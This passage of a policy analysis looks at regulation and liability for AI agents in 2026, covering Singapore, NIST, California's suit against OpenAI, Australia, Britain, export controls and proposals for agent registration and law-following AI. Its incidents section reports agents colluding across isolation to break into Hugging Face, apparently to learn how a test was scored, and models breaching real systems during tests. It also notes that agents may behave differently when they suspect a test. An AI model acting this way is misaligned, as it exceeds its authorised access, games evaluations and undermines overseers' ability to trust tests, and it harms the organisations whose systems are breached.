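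- Keep people accountable. The organisation should decide who answers for the agent, agree on responsibilities with its suppliers, and require human approval at important points, such as before a large payment.
- Use technical controls. It should test whether the agent completes tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly, then release it gradually and keep watching it.
- Prepare the people who use it, by telling them what the agent can do and training them to supervise it.

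Because people who approve an agent's requests all day may stop reading them, the framework recommends checking whether their approvals still catch mistakes. This is more realistic than simply requiring human oversight. The framework is less demanding of the companies that develop the underlying models, and it has no penalties.

American work has concentrated on security. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, asked the public how agents can go wrong, how to measure their security, and how to restrict and monitor what they can reach. In February its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open technical protocols, and research on security and identity. Another part of NIST proposed a project on how computer systems can identify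 which agent is making a request, who authorised it, and what it may do. Nobody has to answer NIST's questions, but CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, did, and stressed that AI systems "do not operate in a technological vacuum" but belong to a wider digital system.

NIST standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. But a judge or jury deciding whether a company took reasonable care may still consider what a recognised standard recommended. An identity standard for agents would also help websites tell them from people.

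### The incidents of 2026

Most of the measures above assume that an agent has a customer. The most serious known incidents happened during developers' own work.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

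Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the test to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

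By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). One involved a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Singapore's advice to limit what an agent can reach would have been right in each of these cases but not enough, because the developers thought they had already limited it. A useful rule would require developers to check that the barriers work before they start the test. None of the British statements on personal agents requires this, and the EU's AI Act mostly covers systems that companies sell or put to use.

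### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

Under this theory, the state doesn't have to prove what OpenAI's staff or the agents intended. Hacking laws generally punish people who break in intentionally, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. The state can instead focus on what the company should have expected and what it did about it, which is how courts deal with a dangerous machine or an escaped animal.

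The main dispute is likely to be whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI could argue that nobody had seen so many agents cooperate in an attack before. The state could argue that OpenAI had some warning by July because its agents had misbehaved in May and June. That argument depends on when OpenAI learned of the earlier incidents, which can't be determined from the dates it published them.

California's AB 316, which bars developers from blaming an AI's autonomy, may help the state less than expected. The law applies when the AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Here the state is the plaintiff, but the break-in was at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover this case. The law also doesn't settle the dispute over foreseeability.

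If California wins, the judgment would give other developers a clearer idea of which safeguards are reasonable, at least for tests of this kind. If the case settles, they will learn little, as drivers did from Uber's and Lyft's settlements. Either way, suing one company after the event is a slow way to guide others that are about to run tests.

### Australia's missing three months

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) describes plans for tougher regulation after a breach of the Medicare portal in June. The Australian government was not told about the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

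The delay seems a better reason for new law than the breach itself. Australia could prosecute or sue over a break-in under existing laws, but only if it knows about it. A duty to report serious incidents within days would also be easy to write without classifying the agent, since it only has to describe the event, such as unauthorised access to somebody else's system.

### Britain prepares for the next one

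The British government has started to take powers of its own. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which agents act beyond their instructions. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving agents and said the government can't rely on developers alone to assess the risks.

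A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with protecting essential services. The amendment aims to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers will set the details in secondary legislation (rules made under an Act) after consultation with industry.

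Critics dislike how much this leaves open. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world they are. The reach abroad is defensible because nearly all of the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, and a power that stopped at the British border would miss them. Enforcing it against a company with no British business would be difficult, though. The broad discretion is more worrying. Leaving the details to ministers makes the rules quicker to write and easier to correct, but Parliament would be voting on a power before anyone knows what firms will have to do.

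### Export controls and the question of licensing

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government could examine the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, but they can also apply inside the United States when a foreign citizen gets access to the technology. A company that offers a model over the internet can't easily tell who all its users are, so it may switch the model off for everyone to comply with a restriction on foreign access. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

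Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, whatever the order calls it. After seeing a competitor lose its best products overnight, a developer is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional.

The opposing argument is that a licence is permission a company must have before it can sell, and no rule here requires one. The government used the power against one company, for less than three weeks, and then let the models return. Officials may also need to act within days when they think a model is dangerous, and the usual rulemaking procedure takes years.

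Lawfare's argument is more convincing for the few largest developers, because what matters to them is whether they can safely refuse. But "licensing" suggests a clearer process than these developers get. An applicant for a drone exemption knew that it had to apply, could read earlier decisions, and got an answer in writing. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Wu's defence of warnings depends on firms being able to tell what the agency wants and to ignore it if they disagree, and these developers can do neither.

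These measures also target models, not agents. They affect agents because nearly all of the popular ones run on a handful of models, and when a model is withdrawn, every product that depends on it stops working. A hospital or bank that had built an agent on one of Anthropic's withdrawn models would have lost that agent too, through no fault of its own.

### China, and a definition that nobody has adopted

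China has used warnings too. In February 2026 its industry ministry warned about OpenClaw, a free agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email and files. The ministry had found badly configured copies that were open to attack, and told users to check their settings and permissions. The following month, government offices and state-owned companies, including large banks, reportedly told staff not to install it on work computers. Because the Chinese state employs so many people, such instructions can restrict a product's use considerably without a new law.

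No regulator appears to have adopted a binding definition of an AI agent, and the closest attempts are descriptive. A March 2026 DRCF paper describes agents as systems that assess goals, plan the work and carry it out on a user's behalf. It also sets out five levels of autonomy, which the law firm Ashurst lists as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The DRCF regulators consider the last two still largely theoretical.

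Ashurst thinks the levels matter because the legal questions grow with autonomy. That description is accurate, but the levels would make poor legal categories because a user can move an agent between levels by changing a setting.

The lack of a legal definition of AI agents has mattered less than one might expect, because the CMA needs to know whether a firm misled its customers, and the FCA needs to know whether a firm arranged a loan. A definition would matter for a duty that applied only to agents, or for a register of them.

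### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on any of these measures yet. Meta changed its terms without resisting, so no court will decide whether British law required it to. Courts have little to review in statements and voluntary frameworks until a regulator penalizes someone, and California's case has only just begun.

A court ruling is needed most on the export controls, though it is perhaps least likely there. Congress exempted decisions under the main export control statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company could still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win, and Anthropic's models became available again before a court would have had much time to hear one.

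The most important American appeals ruling on agents is still the Ninth Circuit's in Amazon's private dispute with Perplexity, which treated the assistant as a tool and the customer as the person using it. When a developer runs its own agents in its own test, there is no customer to treat as the user, so California's case against OpenAI may be simpler than most cases that follow.

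## Which new categories or duties have been proposed for AI agents?

American and British courts mostly treat software as a tool and look for the person using it. This is little help when nobody knows who that person is. Suppose an AI agent on a rented server emails 5,000 small businesses an invoice for a web-domain renewal they never ordered. Two hundred of them pay £240 each, losing £48,000 in total before anyone complains. The victims need somebody to sue, money to recover and a way to stop the emails, but they don't need a new offence, because sending false invoices is already fraud.

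One proposal is to make the agent itself a legal person that can own property and be sued. The European Parliament raised this idea for robots in 2017, and in 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies. Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center argues in a 2026 article that personhood would not solve the problem. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, non-human legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute or replace. The victims of the false invoices could name the agent on a court form, but nobody would have to answer for its acts, and it might have no assets to seize. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also argues that courts can attribute an agent's acts to people without making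 the agent a legal person.

Four other proposals, from scholars and policy writers, would keep people or companies answerable. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of 2026 would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Registration

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) distinguishes rules from the legal infrastructure they depend on, and counts registers of autonomous agents as infrastructure. Hadfield draws this distinction because, under any liability rule, a court must identify a party before ordering it to pay.

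Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register with three tiers:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and brings some legal protection.
- Full registration requires a surety bond, which is a guarantor's promise to pay if the responsible party doesn't, and a contract on resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

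The incentive to register is limited liability, the protection that shareholders have when a company fails. Courts could remove this protection from owners who abuse it, as they sometimes do with sham companies. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, which would attract more registrations without a government order. But limited liability shifts losses to victims, and only the top tier requires a bond. Without compulsory insurance in the lower tiers, a victim might recover less from the owner of a registered agent than from the owner of an unregistered one.

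Rajagopalan proposes a scheme with six layers, drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers (lorry and bus companies): registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay by Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen, quotes her article on how some of these layers would work. Registration would record who is responsible for the agent. Identification would require the agent to disclose its number to each website or business it deals with, much as drones must now broadcast theirs. Before an agent could hold a wallet or make transactions, the responsible party would have to show financial backing in proportion to what the agent may do. Any law-abiding provider could refuse to serve an unregistered agent, which would have the same standing as a ship without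 a nationality.

Maritime law also lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay the people it harmed, even if the owner is bankrupt, abroad or unknown. The money in an AI agent's wallet could be used the same way if a court could seize it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each registered agent to an identified person or company and checking its actions against machine-readable legal instruments while it runs. The paper notes that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

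One objection is that fraudsters won't register. Pearson and Cowen write that an agent could get around the system by running on privately owned hardware, using a provider that ignores the rules, stealing credentials, or paying a person with no money to open an account for it. Registration would then mostly cover agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Rajagopalan answers that operating outside the system gets more expensive as more providers comply.

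That answer works better for ships than for software. A coastguard can see that a ship has no flag, but an unregistered agent can pass for a person using a browser, as several popular products already do. A website that wanted to refuse unregistered agents would have to check its human visitors too, and they would lose some privacy. Server companies could refuse unregistered agents more easily because they can check the identities of their paying customers.

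It is also unclear what the register should count. Pearson and Cowen describe an agent as a script that keeps calling a language model. One script can call several models, and an agent can make copies of itself. Investigators would have learned very little from a separate entry for each of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident. Registering the operator would be simpler. The FAA does this for drone hobbyists, who use one number for all the drones they own.

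### Levels of autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, proposes dividing liability between user and developer according to how independently the agent works. It takes Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as its model.

Under that Act, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the car who could take over is the "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge has committed no offence, and the regulator can take action against the company. The user must still insure the car, make sure children wear seat belts, and take back control when the car gives proper warning. Under an earlier law, from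 2018, the insurer pays the injured person and can then claim the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

Interface would rate agents from 1 to 5 by the breadth of their tasks, who decides when and how they act, and which tools they can use. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mostly liable. At level 5, it does major tasks with minimal human input, and more of the liability falls on developers, meaning both the company that built the model and the one that built the software around it. Level 5 agents might justify strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was. The paper's summary starts shifting liability to developers at level 3, but its main text keeps it with the user at that level.

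The traveller whose agent bought a $620 ticket to the wrong San José would probably bear the loss if the agent had asked her to approve the purchase. If it had bought the ticket without asking, the developer would bear more responsibility. The traveller might still recover nothing, because negligence law often excludes purely financial losses.

Interface acknowledges the main difficulty with tying liability to control. If less control always meant less liability, users could choose the most autonomous agent available and stop worrying about what it did. The paper proposes that users still have a duty to choose an agent sensibly and supervise it where they can. This is fair, but a court would then have to examine both sides' conduct, and the agent's autonomy level would do much less to determine who is liable.

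The comparison with cars is also weaker than the paper suggests. Under the 2024 Act, the government decides in advance whether a particular feature counts as self-driving, rather than grading cars on a five-point scale, and the car's data can show whether that feature was on. Agents have no such approval process, as Interface acknowledges, and researchers have no settled way to measure their autonomy. Users can also change an agent's autonomy in the settings. Detailed logs would help with this, because a court could look at the setting in use when the harm occurred instead of the product's general rating.

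*Acting with AI* (2026) looks at how the user and the agent worked together instead of rating products. It distinguishes cases where the user treats the agent purely as a tool, where the user plans with it, and where the agent deviates on its own. Ordinary product law would still govern the pure tool cases. This approach suits general-purpose agents better than product ratings do, since one person's work with an agent may involve all three in an afternoon.

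### Agency law, one case at a time

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, doubts that anyone can design a legal framework for AI agents from scratch. In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he proposes that judges adapt agency law as disputes arise. Software can't be an agent under that law today, so judges would have to apply its rules by analogy.

Under Ball's proposal, users would be responsible for what their agents do, including crimes the agents commit on their behalf, unless an agent "wildly violates" the scope of its job. The user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's own request would define that scope. Courts have long dealt with similar questions about people. Ball's example is a man hired to move furniture who hits a car on the way to buy packing tape for the job and an unrelated lottery ticket. An AI agent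 that kidnapped an airline boss's son to get a plane ticket would clearly be acting outside its job, while one that chose a bad airline probably wouldn't be.

Disputes would go either to a new arbitration system, perhaps assisted by AI, with appeals to the civil courts, or directly to those courts. Ball left the design of the arbitration system for later.

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) offers some support for this gradual approach, arguing that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) also draws on agency law and on the economic theory of what goes wrong when one person acts for another.

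Law can develop case by case only if disputes reach a court, and disputes over sums like $620 rarely do. Ball's forum could partly solve this by making small claims affordable. But arbitrators usually decide in private, and their decisions don't bind courts. To develop the law, the forum would have to publish its reasons. Even then, the traveller would have little idea from the phrase "wildly violates" whether she would win.

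Desai and Riedl (2026) object to starting with rules made for people. They would first identify the problems and then look for solutions in computer science. They think ordinary software engineering deals with several of these problems, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. They emphasize client-server design, in which one program must request what it needs from another. For example, an airline's or bank's server could reject any payment over $400, so nobody would later have to argue about the agent's authority. This works when the limit is a number, but a server rule against misleading a customer is much harder to write.

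### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes imposing legal duties on AI agents themselves. An agent would become a "legal actor", whose actions could legally count as its own and as breaches of its duties, but it would gain no rights. People would have to design agents that refuse illegal instructions. The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law whenever that helps the user.

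The article suggests several duties that legislators could choose from:

- Developers must take reasonable care to make their agents law-following.
- Nobody may knowingly possess an agent that isn't, apart from listed exceptions.
- Anyone who deploys such an agent is strictly liable.
- Anyone who knowingly uses one is liable.

O'Keefe and colleagues would have agents tested before government bodies use them in high-stakes work. They don't think penalties after the event are enough, because illegal conduct may be hard to detect, a company may have too little money to pay, and legal immunities protect governments from many lawsuits. They are less sure about requiring tests for private firms, which might only have to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

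Critics object that many laws depend on intention, and software has none. The article replies that an intention is largely a plan or a disposition to bring something about, which an agent can have whether or not it has feelings. Courts already infer people's intentions from what they do, and attribute intentions to companies. The article agrees that nobody should blame a knife for a stabbing, but argues that if a knife could tell that a murder was coming and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to. The reply is convincing for the false invoices, because a court would have ample evidence of intention if an agent billed 5,000 businesses for a service it had no record of providing.

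Confirming that the design works is harder. An agent that believes it is in a simulation, as Claude models apparently did in Anthropic's security tests, may not think any law applies. Testing before deployment only partly solves this, because an agent that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently afterwards.

Obeying existing law may also not be enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging when AI systems do so at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around safeguards against market manipulation. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will probably need some new laws as well.

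### Who answers for the false invoices?

The four proposals would give the 200 businesses very different help.

| Proposal | Who could be found | Who would pay | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The registered owner, if there is one | The bond or other financial backing | The server company, or the register by suspending the agent |
| Autonomy levels | Perhaps the model's developer | The developer, if a court held it liable | Nobody who couldn't already |
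| Case-by-case agency law | Nobody, until somebody traces the user | The user, once traced | A court, by ordering the server company to act |
| Law-following AI | Perhaps the agent's developer | The developer or deployer, if traced | The agent, by refusing to send the invoices |

Registration helps most, but only if the server company has to check for it. Pearson and Cowen suggest making businesses that deal with unregistered agents liable for what those agents do. That would give victims a defendant with money and the server company a strong reason to check. But the company may not be able to tell an agent from any other program, so a practical rule would require it to verify every customer.

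Under the autonomy scheme, the agent would be at level 5, so most of the liability would move to the developer. If the fraudster had downloaded a free model, its developer might never have dealt with him and couldn't switch it off. Britain's rules for self-driving cars avoid this problem because no car is authorised until a company has accepted responsibility for it.

Agency law can't be applied until someone identifies a user, and Ball's arbitration system would normally bind only people who had agreed to it, which the 200 businesses had not done. Ordinary courts, however, can act against people who have not been identified. In 2017 the High Court in London froze the assets of "persons unknown" after hackers got into a company's email and sent false payment instructions.

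A law-following agent would prevent the fraud, so a fraudster would look for a different agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest designing AI chips that run only certified agents. If the server company used such chips, the fraudster would have to find other hardware, but the chips would also restrict many people who have done nothing wrong.

Some victims may not need any of these schemes. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse consumers and very small businesses up to £85,000 for most frauds of this kind, if the victim paid by bank transfer within the UK. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. A shop with three employees could get most of its £240 back without anyone finding out whether a person or an agent wrote the invoice.

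### Which proposals need a definition of "agent"?

The autonomy scheme depends most on definitions, because it needs a boundary between each level and the next. It is also the easiest to design around. A developer could move a product from level 5 to level 3, where the user bears more of the liability, by adding a pop-up that asks the user to approve each plan. Interface hopes developers will respond with better controls, and some would. But if users approve plans out of habit, the developer will have reduced its liability without making the product safer.

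A compulsory register would need a definition too. A firm could avoid registering by splitting its agent into several programs that each do one step, or by selling it as "workflow software". Rajagopalan's requirement for financial backing suggests a way to limit this, because it applies to agents that hold a wallet or make transactions. If a rule covered any software that can spend money without a person's approval, a firm could escape it only by removing that ability or adding a real approval step. Werbach's incentives create the opposite problem, because firms may try to register ordinary software as agents if registration brings limited liability.

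O'Keefe and colleagues say they don't yet have a legal definition of an AI agent. Their article concerns systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, but a firm could escape that definition by leaving out one ability. A broader definition would cover a lot of harmless software. The difficulty is smaller for government work, where an agency could make compliance with the law a condition of buying any software that acts on its behalf. A supplier would then gain nothing by arguing that its product wasn't an agent.

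Ball's approach needs no definition, and he thinks any threshold would be arbitrary. He notes that GPT-4 could write poems about thermodynamics, while a trading program that couldn't write a line might make millions of dollars in a day. Under his approach, firms would have no threshold to design around, but they could use the user agreement instead, since the developer writes it and it helps to set the scope of the agent's job. If the agreement said that the agent may take any step it considers useful, hardly anything would be a wild violation. To prevent this, courts would have to give more weight to what the user asked for, or rely on consumer law to strike out such terms.
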